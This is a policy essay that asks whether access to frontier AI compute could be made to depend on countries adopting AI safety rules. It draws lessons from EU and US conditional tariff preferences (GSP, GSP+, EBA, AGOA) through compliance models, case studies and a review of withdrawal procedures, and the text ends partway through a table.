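# Making access to frontier AI compute depend on safety rules: lessons from conditional trade preferences

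## The proposal and the trade record it is compared with

Conditional access to AI compute is a proposed way to spread AI safety rules between countries. Training and running advanced AI takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and a small group of companies and governments decides who gets them. Some researchers suggest that this group should supply only countries that adopt safety rules, such as required testing of the most capable models (frontier models) before release. Giving a benefit only to recipients that meet stated conditions is called conditionality, and trade policy has a long record of it. Since the 1970s, rich economies have charged lower import duties on goods from poorer countries, and many now ask for commitments on labour rights, human rights and other domestic matters in return.

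Suppose a government wants to host a large cluster of advanced chips. It has the land, power and money, but it needs an export licence from the supplier's government. That government will grant the licence if the country passes a law requiring developers of frontier models to be licensed and sets up a body to test those models. Will the country pass the law, and will it still enforce it some years later, once the cluster is running and the developer has become an important employer?

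Requests on this scale already exist. According to CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), the 2025 agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates included plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that even a 100-megawatt data centre in the US is worth about $10 billion over its life, and that each year of delay costs roughly $550 million of that. Their estimate concerns delays in building permits and grid connections, but a chip licence that arrived a year late would presumably cost an operator a similar amount.

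### Compute and who supplies it

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. The research group Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same rated speed. The unit is rough, because chips with equal ratings can perform differently on real work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about seventeen times as much as two years earlier. One million H100-equivalents would let a laboratory carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

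A country or firm can get compute in three ways. It can buy chips and install them in its own data centre. It can rent capacity from a cloud company, as do OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use. Or it can get only model access, which means sending requests to a model on someone else's servers and receiving the output, without holding the chips or the model. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer their models through the clouds of partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

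What a safety rule could do in a country depends partly on which kind of access to compute the country wants. A country with its own cluster, or a very large rental contract, might become home to a frontier developer, and a duty to license and test frontier models would then apply to that developer. A country that only uses models over the internet has no such developer, so a licensing law would have little effect there, though the country could still promise to report incidents or restrict dangerous uses. Epoch AI estimates that the leading frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a condition attached to all advanced chips would apply to many customers who will never train a frontier model.

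The supply of AI compute is concentrated at every stage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chips account for over 60 per cent of total compute and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad. The split by location is similar. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

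This concentration gives a government something to bargain with. CNAS thinks policy can control chips because they are physical goods with few makers, whereas algorithms and know-how spread easily. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to its adversaries since 2022, and a rule of January 2025, since rescinded, would have capped exports to most of the world. Many buyer countries have little compute of their own. The European Union hosts less than 5 per cent of total high-performance compute, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues could identify no major working cluster in Australia, Italy or South Korea. There is also no second supplier of comparable size yet. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese maker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

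### The tariff schemes

A tariff preference is an import duty lower than the one charged to other trading partners, and the gap between the two is called the preference margin. If the margin is 20 per cent, a buyer pays two dollars less duty on ten dollars' worth of shirts from a country with the preference than on the same shirts from a country without it, and so has a reason to order from the first country. Lesotho's average margin in the US market was about that large in 2023, according to *Trade Preferences Outlook 2025* (2026), a report by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. The importing country grants the preference on its own authority, asks for no tariff cut in exchange, and can change or end it at short notice, whereas a trade agreement binds both sides.

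The broadest schemes go by the name of GSP, the Generalised Scheme (in the US, System) of Preferences. The EU's version has three parts, which the European Commission's *Generalised Scheme of Preferences covering the period 2023-2025* (2026) sets out:

- Standard GSP lowers duties on about two thirds of product lines, and removes them on some of these, for low- and lower-middle-income countries that have no other preferential trade deal with the EU.
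- GSP+ removes the duties on about two thirds of product lines. It is open to economically vulnerable countries that ratify and effectively implement a list of international conventions on human rights, labour, the environment and good governance.
- Everything But Arms (EBA) gives the least developed countries, a United Nations category, duty-free entry for all goods except arms and ammunition. It has no expiry date.

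The GSP+ list contains 27 conventions now and will contain 32 from 1 January 2027, when a new regulation takes effect, according to *The New EU Generalised Scheme of Preferences* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Every beneficiary, including countries in the other two arrangements, must not violate the principles of 15 core conventions on human and labour rights until the end of 2026, as GSP Hub's *Conventions* explains, or of all 32 conventions from 2027. GSP+ countries must also ratify the conventions on their list and put them into practice.

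The scheme covers 65 countries, with 11 in standard GSP, 8 in GSP+ and 46 in EBA. In 2024 the EU imported almost €60 billion of goods under it, which saved an estimated €5 billion in duty, or around 8 per cent of the goods' value. Clothing made up 59 per cent of the trade. The imports and savings are spread very unevenly, and not in proportion to what the EU requires of each country. About half of the imports, and more than €3 billion of the savings, fell under EBA, which doesn't require countries to ratify anything. Bangladesh alone accounted for €19 billion of the imports. GSP+, which has stricter requirements, covered €11.5 billion of imports, of which €7.1 billion came from Pakistan, so evidence about GSP+ comes from one large exporter and seven smaller ones.

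The United States also has, or had, a general scheme, which Congress first authorised in the Trade Act of 1974, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generalized System of Preferences (GSP)*. By the count of the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, the scheme waived duties on about 3,500 product lines from 119 countries. Those countries had to meet 15 criteria, including ones on labour standards, intellectual property, expropriation and cooperation against terrorism. Some of the criteria protect people in the recipient country and others protect American companies, which makes it harder to say what the scheme as a whole was for.

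Congress let the US GSP programme lapse on 31 December 2020. UNCTAD counts 14 times that Congress had revived it retroactively after earlier lapses, but this time it was still inactive in December 2025. A law signed in September 2026 renewed other trade programmes. The Ways and Means Committee's *Ways and Means Trade Priorities Signed into Law to Counter China* (2026) lists those for Africa and Haiti but does not mention GSP. As far as the public record shows, GSP remains lapsed. A lapse removes preferences from every beneficiary regardless of conduct, unlike withdrawal, which suspends one country's preferences for breaking the conditions. During a lapse, the US has no GSP duty reductions that it can threaten to withdraw.

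The African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA), the US scheme for sub-Saharan Africa, dates from 2000 and is in force. It is much more generous than GSP, the general scheme. In 2023 it covered 99 per cent of the dutiable imports from eligible countries, against about 40 per cent for GSP. UNCTAD counts 35 eligible countries, while NTU's *Trump extends flagship US-Africa trade agreement for a year* (2026) gives 32. DW reported that exports under the act came to $8.23 billion in 2024, about half of them from South Africa. The eligibility rules concern the rule of law, political pluralism, corruption, human rights, intellectual property and market access, and a beneficiary must not undermine US national security or foreign policy.

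AGOA expired on 30 September 2025. A law of February 2026 restored it retroactively, but only until the end of that year, according to the US trade representative's *Statement from Ambassador Jamieson Greer* (2026). The September 2026 law extended it through the end of 2028, according to Law360's *US Extends Trade Programs With African Countries, Haiti*. That law made no substantive change to AGOA's terms, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026).

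### What a condition can ask for

A recipient must meet entry conditions before a benefit starts and continuing conditions to keep it. GSP+ has both, since a country must ratify the conventions to get in and implement them to stay. The 2027 regulation tightens the entry conditions. Applicants will have to submit a plan of action for carrying out the conventions, and the eight present members must apply again, with a transition period that runs to the end of 2028. Least developed countries enter EBA automatically, so all the pressure on them has to come from the possibility of withdrawal. For compute, an entry condition might be a licensing law passed before the first shipment of chips, and a continuing condition might be a duty to test each new model and report serious incidents for as long as the cluster runs.

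Entry conditions are easy to verify, but they encourage paper ratification, in which a government ratifies a convention without changing enforcement or practice. The European Commission calls ratification a necessary first step but concedes that it does not uphold standards on its own. A government may also ratify for reasons unrelated to the condition. Bangladesh has ratified all 27 current conventions and the five that the new regulation adds, although EBA does not require it to ratify any of them.

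Conditions also differ in what they protect, which is easy to miss with AI because people use "safe" and "secure" almost interchangeably. Safety obligations, such as testing models, licensing developers and reporting incidents, are meant to reduce the dangers that come from AI systems themselves. Security conditions are meant to keep chips and models out of the wrong hands. They may require a data centre to screen its customers, account for its chips or guard against model theft. Preventing model theft serves both purposes, since whoever steals a frontier model can run it outside any safety rule. In general, though, a country could meet either set of conditions in full and ignore the other, for example by securing its data centres but letting them train untested models.

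Suppliers have a stake in security because diversion, in which chips or their computing power pass to a user the supplier meant to exclude, defeats the purpose of an export control. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute there. This helps explain why CNAS, writing about partnerships with the Gulf states, asks for stronger enforcement and for safeguards that preserve the American lead, but does not ask those states to regulate their own developers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues treat safety as something for democracies to work on together, through joint research and common standards for reporting incidents, and do not make it a condition of entry.

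Tariff schemes have a counterpart to a security condition in their rules of origin, which determine whether a shirt counts as a product of the beneficiary country. These rules stop a third country from shipping its goods through the beneficiary to pay the lower duty. Safety obligations instead resemble the schemes' promises on labour and human rights. In both cases, the supplier offers a benefit that it has no duty to give and can take back, and the recipient is a sovereign state that writes its own laws and can refuse. The supplier wants changes inside that state, including new statutes, inspectors, and officials willing to act against local firms. How far the likeness extends is a separate question, but conditional trade preferences have been tried in dozens of countries over decades, and some have been withdrawn. The US suspended Bangladesh from GSP in 2013 and removed Ethiopia from AGOA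 in 2022, and the EU withdrew part of Cambodia's EBA preferences in 2020.

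## When the threat of losing access changes behaviour: the theory

A government that receives a conditional benefit can do what the conditions require, or it can ignore them and risk losing the benefit. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, describe this choice with a participation constraint: a state or firm accepts a demand only if refusing would leave it worse off. The most a supplier can demand is therefore whatever the recipient would lose by refusing. In trade schemes a refusal only sometimes leads to withdrawal, so the simplest version needs a probability. The recipient complies when

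p × V > C

- V is the value of the benefit to the recipient's government.
- C is what compliance costs that government, beyond what it would have done anyway.
- p is how much a failure to comply raises the probability of withdrawal.

The supplier decides after a breach. It withdraws the benefit when

G + R > L

- G is its direct gain from withdrawal, such as relief for home producers or approval from voters.
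- R is the gain in reputation, because other recipients will take the next threat more seriously.
- L is its own loss, such as dearer imports or a damaged alliance.

The supplier's decision determines p. To estimate p, a recipient has to guess how likely the supplier is to notice a breach and, if it does, how likely G + R is to exceed L. If the supplier notices half of all breaches and would act on a fifth of those, p is only 10 per cent, however strict the regulation looks.

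### How each term can fail

Compliance is worth the burden only if it makes withdrawal less likely. While the US GSP programme remains lapsed, p is zero, and the only reason to comply is the hope of renewal. Alliances can also lower p. *Politicized Trade* (2017), a study of the same programme, finds that countries politically aligned with the United States face investigation as often as others but are significantly less likely to lose their benefits.

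The supplier's motives matter for the same reason. *Protecting Workers Abroad and Industries at Home* (Hafner-Burton, Mosley and Galantucci) asks whether the US enforces its worker-rights conditions sincerely or uses them as a pretext for protecting its own industries. If protection is the motive, a country's risk of suspension depends mostly on whether its exports compete with American goods, and improving its labour law would do little to reduce that risk.

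V falls when the recipient has somewhere else to go. A tariff preference lets the supplier threaten to buy less, and by Clayton and colleagues' account such threats are strongest when other buyers are scarce. A chip exporter threatens not to sell, which hurts most when the recipient cannot find a substitute. For a complete cut-off they derive the loss as

loss = β / (σ − 1) × ln[1 / (1 − Ω)]

Here Ω is the share of the country's input spending that goes on the threatened goods, σ (greater than 1) measures how easily the country can replace them, and β, between 0 and 1, captures returns to scale. If β is close to 1 and Ω is 0.1, the country loses about 10 per cent of its output when σ is 2, but less than 3 per cent when σ is 5. A country that expects a cut-off may start making the goods at home before anyone threatens it, so V can shrink while the supplier still believes it is high.

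C is partly political. Some reforms cost money, but others, such as letting opponents organise or prosecuting the security services, could end a government's hold on power. Pakistan's exporters and their EU customers saved about €732 million in duty in 2024 through GSP+. Yet the European Commission finds that Pakistan regressed in a number of areas between 2023 and 2025, with more enforced disappearances and extrajudicial killings and no accountability for those responsible. For a government that considers such methods essential, a larger tariff benefit may make no difference.

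Research reviewed in *Using the Carrot as the Stick* finds that threats of severe costs win concessions far more often. But the economist Barrett (2008) points out in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. A preference worth billions to the recipient also supports billions in trade for the supplier's importers, so V and L tend to grow together, and p falls as L grows. A supplier's concern for its reputation can partly offset this. As Clayton and colleagues note, a supplier with dozens of recipients may accept a loss on one to deter breaches by the rest. But by the same logic, each breach it lets pass weakens its threats against all the others.

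### A worked example: Cabo Verde

Cabo Verde, an island state off West Africa that exports mostly prepared fish to the EU, has had GSP+ since 2012. According to the European Commission, the country avoids €12.0 million in duty under GSP+ and would avoid €3.9 million under standard GSP. If the EU withdrew GSP+ and Cabo Verde fell back to the standard scheme, it would lose €8.1 million in duty savings. The Commission gives no year for these figures, but they appear to be annual, since it separately puts the 2024 saving at about €11 million.

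Now suppose the condition is better labour inspection. Cabo Verde has 15 inspectors for roughly 200,000 workers, a number the Commission calls "gravely inadequate". Assume that a proper inspectorate would cost an extra €1 million a year, a figure invented for this example.

| p (rise in the yearly probability of withdrawal) | Expected loss per year (p × €8.1 million) | Exceeds the assumed €1 million cost? |
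|---|---|---|
| 1% | €0.08 million | No |
| 5% | €0.41 million | No |
| 10% | €0.81 million | No |
| 15% | €1.22 million | Yes |
| 25% | €2.03 million | Yes |
| 50% | €4.05 million | Yes |

The break-even probability is just over 12 per cent if a withdrawal lasts one year. If it lasted five, the country would lose €40.5 million before discounting, and a yearly probability of 2.5 per cent would be enough. The length of time the recipient expects to be shut out therefore matters as much as how likely it thinks withdrawal is.

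The benefit may also end for other reasons. The World Bank moved Cabo Verde into the upper-middle-income group in 2025, and a country that stays there for three consecutive years loses GSP altogether. Cabo Verde may have only a few years of preferences left, so its government has less reason to spend money on keeping them.

The duty saved is only a rough measure of V. European importers keep part of it and the rest goes first to fish processors, whereas the treasury would pay the inspectors. But a country that loses its preference may lose orders and jobs worth far more than the duty. After the EU withdrew part of Cambodia's preferences in 2020, the EU's share of Cambodian exports fell from 28 to 17 per cent, and factory closures and work suspensions affected about 150,000 workers, according to UNCTAD, though the pandemic struck the same year.

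Good behaviour does not prove that the threat is working either. Cabo Verde scores 92 out of 100 in Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties, and the European Commission judges its compliance to be high. But its C may be close to zero for many of the conventions, in which case it would comply even without the threat.

### Why governments ratify and then do little

In the model, countries may ratify a convention without implementing it once we treat ratification and implementation as separate parts of compliance. Ratifying is cheap, and anyone can check it. Suppose the legal work and reporting cost Cabo Verde €50,000 a year (again an assumption). Cabo Verde ratifies, because refusing would almost certainly keep it out of GSP+ and so risk €8.1 million to save €50,000.

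Enforcement is expensive and hard to observe from Brussels. Suppose the EU has a 30 per cent chance of establishing that inspection is inadequate, and a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing GSP+ once it has. Then p is 3 per cent and the expected loss is €0.24 million, well below the inspectorate's assumed cost of €1 million. A government that cares only about cost would therefore ratify all the required conventions without hiring any inspectors.

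The actual pattern is close to this. All eight GSP+ countries have kept all 27 conventions ratified, but the European Commission describes enforcement of labour rights as uneven and labour inspectorates as often short of capacity. Outsiders can also learn little from official records in Cabo Verde, where inspectors have never detected a case of child labour even though a national survey found a rate of 4.2 per cent.

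Poverty would produce much the same pattern without any calculation by the government, since poor states can sign treaties more easily than they can pay inspectors. Visibility alone is also not enough to secure compliance. Cabo Verde's reports under the convention against racial discrimination have been overdue since 2006, even though the lapse is public and would be easy to fix. Presumably nobody expects the EU to withdraw preferences over a late report.

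### Why entry conditions can bite harder

Before a country joins a scheme, the supplier can refuse it by doing nothing. No importer depends on the preference yet and no factory will close, so L is small. For anything the supplier can check at that point, p is close to 1. With €8.1 million a year at stake, a government in Cabo Verde's position would accept reforms costing almost that much annually to join. Once it had joined, facing a 10 per cent chance of withdrawal, it would spend at most €0.81 million a year to stay.

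An entry condition is weak because the recipient has to satisfy it only once. It can pass the required law, collect the benefit and then stop enforcing the law. Barrett similarly argues that trade penalties in a climate treaty would have to apply to members that break the rules as well as to countries that stay out. Otherwise, countries could avoid the obligation by joining.

The EU will soon have more entry decisions to make. Countries that graduate from least-developed status leave EBA after a three-year transition and then have to qualify for GSP+ or accept the standard scheme. The European Commission estimates, based on 2024 trade, that today's EBA countries would together save about €3.3 billion a year under GSP+ but only €0.75 billion under standard GSP. Bangladesh, Laos and Nepal were due to graduate in 2026, although Bangladesh has asked for a three-year deferral. The prospect of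 having to apply for GSP+ may be one reason Bangladesh has already ratified conventions that EBA does not require.

Making existing members reapply, as the EU's new regulation does, restores some of this leverage. How much it restores depends on L. For a large exporter such as Pakistan, rejecting its application would disrupt the same supply chains as withdrawing its preferences.

### The selection problem

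If countries seldom suspend the trade preferences they grant, recipients may be complying because they fear losing access, or they may not take the threat seriously. We therefore can't judge whether the threat works just by counting suspensions.

Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, sets out the reasoning as a game with three moves. One state threatens to interrupt trade unless another meets a demand. The target gives in or stands firm. If it stands firm, the first state either carries out the threat or backs down. Sanctions hurt both sides, so if each knew how much sanctions would hurt the other and they could divide the issue in any proportion, they would settle beforehand. The target would give in to a threat it believed, and the first state would not make a threat that was bound to fail, so no state would ever impose sanctions.

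In the models Drezner reviews, states impose sanctions when one side misjudges the other's resolve, neither trusts the other to keep a bargain, or the issue allows no compromise. In each case the threat has failed before sanctions begin, so studies that cover only imposed sanctions draw on a sample made up largely of failures.

To test this, Drezner used 195 disputes from US policy on market access, labour standards and the environment, where threats are on record because the law requires officials to announce them formally. He counted a case as a success only if the target changed its behaviour as well as its promises.

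| Aim of the US | Cases that ended at the threat | Success rate | Cases with sanctions imposed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening markets | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Labour standards (GSP) | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environmental protection | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

The labour cases come from the US GSP programme itself. Of the 26 threats that the US did not carry out, 15 led to significant concessions and 11 to only nominal ones. None of the seven suspensions led to significant concessions. So the US imposed sanctions in seven of the 18 cases without significant concessions, or 39 per cent. That is a rough estimate of p for a country already under formal threat. For a country that the US has not singled out, p must be lower.

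Countries that can reform easily give in at the threat stage, which leaves the stubborn ones for suspension. The table therefore doesn't show that a supplier would do better by choosing threats over suspensions. Drezner also concedes that the cases might overstate how well threats work, because governments may avoid making threats they expect to fail. They could instead understate it, since some countries comply to avoid being threatened in the first place. *How effective is trade conditionality?* (Mangini 2024) studies this last group and finds, using quasi-experimental methods, that states do adjust their policies to manage the risk of losing GSP.

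### A threat that worked unused: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members agreed to ban trade with non-members in those chemicals and in products containing them. According to *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), such rules are meant to give outsiders a reason to join and to stop them from benefiting from other countries' efforts without making their own. Barrett writes that members have never had to impose the restrictions. The treaty had 170 member states when DeSombre surveyed it in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*.

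Barrett explains that outsiders believed the threat because members stood to gain directly from carrying it out. Without a trade ban, production could have moved to countries outside the treaty, a problem known as leakage. Cutting off trade would have prevented this. In the model's terms, G was large enough on its own, so members did not need to care about R.

Countries had reasons to join besides the threat, though. By July 2007, rich countries had put $2.27 billion into a fund to pay poorer countries' costs of complying. Substitutes for the chemicals were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the old products were well placed to sell the new ones. All of this lowered C. DeSombre calls the experience "remarkably particular", and nobody can say how many countries would have joined for the money alone.

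Few labour or human-rights conditions have Montreal's main advantage. A higher duty on shirts does not itself free a jailed trade unionist, and any direct gain to the supplier has little to do with the condition's purpose. Compute could be closer to Montreal, because a supplier that fears an untested model would reduce the danger by withholding the chips needed to train it, provided the developer could not get them elsewhere.

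### Telling an effective threat from an empty one

Counting breaches as well as suspensions is one way to tell whether the threat works or is empty. If it works, serious breaches that the supplier knows about should be rare and the supplier should act on most of them, whereas if it is empty, such breaches should be common and go unpunished. Pakistan's recent record favours the view that the threat is empty, since the European Commission documented the deterioration and Pakistan still has GSP+. But Pakistan also narrowed the scope of the death penalty in those years, and its record might have been worse without the scheme.

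Timing can provide better evidence that a threat worked. A reform that comes just before a deadline, after years of delay, is hard to explain without the threat. In 2003 the EU prepared to retaliate against US steel tariffs that the World Trade Organization had ruled illegal. As Barrett recounts, it chose politically sensitive goods to target, including citrus fruit from Florida, and set a date in December for its own tariffs. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before that date, and the EU never imposed its tariffs.

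The best test of whether the threat works would be to see how practice changes when the stake changes for reasons unrelated to conduct. The US lapse of 2020 is one such change. If fear of losing GSP had been keeping labour standards up, they should have slipped afterwards in countries that relied heavily on the programme, compared with similar countries that barely used it. If the threat had no effect, standards should have changed similarly in both groups. Hope of another retroactive renewal would blur the result, because countries would still have something to lose. Cabo Verde would be a cleaner case if it leaves GSP on income grounds, because it could not expect a later renewal. The test would have to measure inspections, prosecutions and working conditions rather than ratification, since a government that stops enforcing a convention has little reason to formally renounce it.

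## How trade preferences are granted, monitored and withdrawn

To estimate its risk of losing a preference, a recipient can start with the supplier's law, which determines what the supplier may demand, who rules on a breach and how long that takes. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 978/2012* (2012) contains the EU's present rules, and their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1395* (2026) replaces it on 1 January 2027. The United States runs its schemes quite differently, and World Trade Organization (WTO) law limits which countries any supplier can favour.

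### Which countries a supplier may favour

Each WTO member must normally charge all other members the same tariffs. A 1979 decision, the Enabling Clause, lets rich members charge developing countries less, provided that they do not discriminate among those countries. In 2002 India complained that the EU was discriminating. The EU gave extra tariff cuts to twelve countries, eleven in Latin America plus Pakistan, to help them fight the drug trade, but not to India, which competes with Pakistan in clothing.

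The panel that first heard the case, EC–Tariff Preferences, ruled that every developing country must get the same preferences, with narrow exceptions such as better terms for the least developed countries. This would have barred most conditional schemes. In April 2004 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected that reading but still found against the EU. It held that a country granting preferences may treat developing countries differently if it offers the same preferences to all those that share the development, financial or trade need behind them. The need must be established by an objective standard, which can be broad recognition in a multilateral treaty. The drug scheme failed because its list of twelve countries was closed, with no criteria for adding or removing any.

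In 2005 the EU replaced the drug scheme with GSP+, which any country could join by meeting published criteria that refer to international conventions rather than the EU's own standards. The WTO ruling on the drug scheme helps explain why GSP+ relies so heavily on ratification, which is objective and open to every country but a poor measure of practice. No WTO panel has ruled on whether ratifying a human-rights treaty meets a development need, so the legality of GSP+ is still untested. The United States instead obtained a waiver from WTO members for AGOA, which excludes every country outside sub-Saharan Africa.

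### Getting into GSP+

Under Article 9 of the 2012 regulation, a country must first qualify on economic grounds, by being both eligible for standard GSP and economically vulnerable. A country counts as vulnerable if, on three-year averages, its seven largest product groups make up more than 75 per cent of its GSP exports to the EU and it supplies less than 7.4 per cent of what the EU imports from all GSP countries.

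The country must also have ratified all 27 conventions. It must not have attached a reservation (a declaration that exempts it from part of a treaty) that the convention forbids or that defeats the convention's purpose. The bodies that monitor the conventions must not have identified a "serious failure" of implementation in their latest conclusions. For human and labour rights, these bodies are mostly committees of independent experts who examine governments' reports.

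Relying on treaty bodies keeps the test close to the objective standard the WTO wants and spares the EU from judging compliance with 27 conventions by itself. But treaty bodies depend heavily on what governments send them. When a country stops reporting, as Cabo Verde did under the convention against racial discrimination, the treaty body has less evidence from recent years on which to base a finding of serious failure.

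The government then makes binding promises to keep the conventions ratified and implement them effectively, to accept the reporting and review that each convention requires, and to cooperate with the EU's own monitoring. The European Commission examines the request and admits the country through a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) can veto. A country with weak enforcement can therefore enter as long as no treaty body has called it a serious failure, but it is then bound by its promise to implement the conventions effectively.

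### Monitoring

Article 13 requires the Commission to monitor ratification and implementation by examining the treaty bodies' conclusions, and requires the country to supply whatever information the Commission needs. In practice, officials do much of this through dialogue, sending each government a list of concerns, discussing the replies and visiting the country.

The 2012 text also required a report to Parliament and the Council every two years from 2016, with a conclusion on whether each country respects its undertakings. The European Commission's latest report, issued in July 2026, covers three years. Even after a bad report, the Commission must decide that it has a "reasonable doubt" about the country's compliance before it can start a withdrawal, and the regulation doesn't define how much evidence that requires.

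### Two routes to withdrawal

Under Article 15, the Commission must open a procedure once it has a reasonable doubt about whether a country is keeping its GSP+ undertakings, and the country then bears the burden of proof. If the country has not kept them, the Commission must withdraw GSP+ for all or some of its products. The country would still have standard GSP.

The European Parliament and Council provided a different withdrawal route in Article 19 for standard GSP and EBA countries, which have given no undertakings, though it also applies to GSP+ countries. The Commission needs evidence of a "serious and systematic violation" of the principles in the 15 core human-rights and labour conventions, and even then it may choose not to withdraw preferences. Full withdrawal under this article is harsher for a country because its exports then face normal duties. The article also covers goods made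 by prison labour, poor customs controls on drugs, unfair trading practices and breaches of fisheries conservation rules.

The Commission controls both routes. To open a case, it consults a committee of member-state officials, whose opinion is not binding. To withdraw preferences, it adopts another delegated act. Either Parliament or the Council can block a withdrawal, but neither can order one.

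### What changes in 2027

The new regulation adds five conventions to the list and replaces the Kyoto Protocol with the Paris Agreement. One of the five is the International Labour Organization's convention on labour inspection, so a shortage of labour inspectors like Cabo Verde's will be directly relevant to compliance with a listed convention.

Some small changes in wording may matter more than the longer list. At entry, the Commission will decide for itself whether a serious failure exists, using any available information, instead of simply checking whether a treaty body has identified one. The regulation also now defines effective implementation, and the definition covers special economic zones and export processing zones, where governments sometimes relax labour law.

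Applicants must submit a plan of action that includes a timetable and, where relevant, names the institutions responsible. The plan becomes public once the country joins, and the Commission must visit at least once every three-year cycle to check progress. The published plan gives outsiders something specific to hold a government to, although the timetable need only be "indicative".

The economic test becomes easier because the European Parliament and Council dropped the 7.4 per cent ceiling, mainly to help countries that leave the least-developed category. Bangladesh, which supplies about a third of imports under the scheme, would almost certainly have failed the old test. But Article 33 withdraws the tariff cut on clothing from any large supplier outside EBA whose share of clothing imports from all beneficiary countries exceeds 37 per cent. Bangladesh exports mostly clothing and probably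 exceeds that share. It could comply with every convention and still lose the preference it values most, which would weaken its reason to comply.

From 2027, countries can also lose preferences for serious and systematic violations of the conventions on the environment and governance. GSP+ countries already risked losing GSP+ over these conventions, because their undertakings covered the full list, but the risk is new for standard GSP and EBA countries. A least developed country could in principle lose duty-free access for violating the principles of the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, even if it never ratified the convention. Exporting goods made with prohibited child labour or forced labour also becomes grounds for withdrawal.

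Current GSP+ members must reapply by the end of 2028. Pakistan Today's *EU flags Pakistan GSP+ compliance shortcomings* (2026) reports a warning in the July 2026 review that Pakistan must fix shortcomings to stay eligible. Officials quoted in Geo News' *Pakistan to seek fresh EU GSP+ status from January 2027* (2026) expect "hectic lobbying". Sri Lanka's deputy finance minister told parliament that his country will also reapply, according to Daily FT's *Govt. to reapply for GSP+ under EU's new 10-year framework*.

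Under Article 51(3), a country that applies by the deadline keeps its preferences while the Commission assesses the request. The regulation sets no limit on how long the assessment may take, though the Commission can set deadlines in later rules. A difficult application could therefore stay open for a long time, with the applicant keeping its preferences throughout.

### The link to returning migrants

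The most disputed addition allows the EU to withdraw preferences from countries that do not take back their own nationals who are in the EU illegally. Article 22 makes this a long process:

1. The Commission finds that a country is not cooperating enough and proposes visa restrictions against it under a separate law, the Visa Code.
2. It holds talks with that country on readmission for at least 12 months.
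3. If cooperation is still insufficient and the shortcomings are "serious and systematic", it assesses whether withdrawal would be proportionate. It must consider whether withdrawal would improve cooperation and what the country's social and economic situation is, and publish its conclusions.
4. It opens the ordinary withdrawal procedure, which can take another 18 months.

EBA countries have further protection. Their 12 months start only once the Council has adopted the visa restrictions, the withdrawal power does not apply to them before 1 January 2029, and member states can block the opening of a case. For every country, the Commission must rely on objective data and consider steps towards better cooperation. It must also assess in its reports on the scheme whether the link is needed. The law passed by 459 votes to 127, with 70 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Generalised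 scheme of tariff preferences* (2026).

Readmission differs from the labour and human-rights conditions because the EU itself gains when a country complies. That could make the threat more believable, but it makes the condition harder to defend as an answer to the recipient's development needs. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council point to a UN development goal on orderly migration and to states' duty under customary law to readmit their nationals. It is unclear whether these grounds would satisfy the 2004 test.

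### The American route

While the US GSP programme ran, a country had to be taking steps to give its workers internationally recognised rights in order to keep its preferences. The Trade Act defines these rights as freedom of association, collective bargaining, freedom from forced labour, a minimum working age, and acceptable pay, hours and safety. A government with bad factories could pass this test if it had a convincing reform programme. The law does not list conventions that a country must ratify, and ratifying every labour convention did not guarantee a pass.

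Cases usually began with a petition from outside government. Anyone could ask the US trade representative to review a country, and unions and human-rights groups filed many of the labour petitions. A committee of officials from several agencies decided whether to accept the petition, held a hearing and made a recommendation. The president made the final decision and could suspend some or all of a country's preferences. To end a country's membership, the president had to give that country and Congress 60 days' notice.

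When officials accept a petition, they must discuss the breach in public. In the EU, outsiders can complain through an online system that the Commission set up in 2020. The new regulation recognises these complaints as a basis for opening a case but gives complainants no right to a hearing. American petitioners cannot compel a result. The president may keep a country in the scheme despite its labour record if that serves the national economic interest, and in 1990 a federal court dismissed a suit by labour and human-rights groups that wanted stricter enforcement. Reviews also have no final deadline. The union federation AFL-CIO petitioned against Bangladesh in 2007, six years before the suspension.

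Under AGOA, the president must review every country each year, without waiting for a petition, and decide whether it has met the eligibility criteria or is making "continual progress" towards them. If a country is doing neither, the president must end its eligibility, but the president alone judges what counts as progress. Since 2015 the president has also been able to suspend benefits for selected products and to open a review at any time, including at the request of an interested party. A trade association for American used-clothing exporters made such a request in 2017, when East African governments were planning to restrict imports of second-hand clothes.

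### Where the law is fast and where it is slow

The times below run from the formal notice to the return of higher duties. The EU figures are calculated as if each step took as long as the law allows.

| Procedure | Steps after the notice | Time until duties rise |
|---|---|---|
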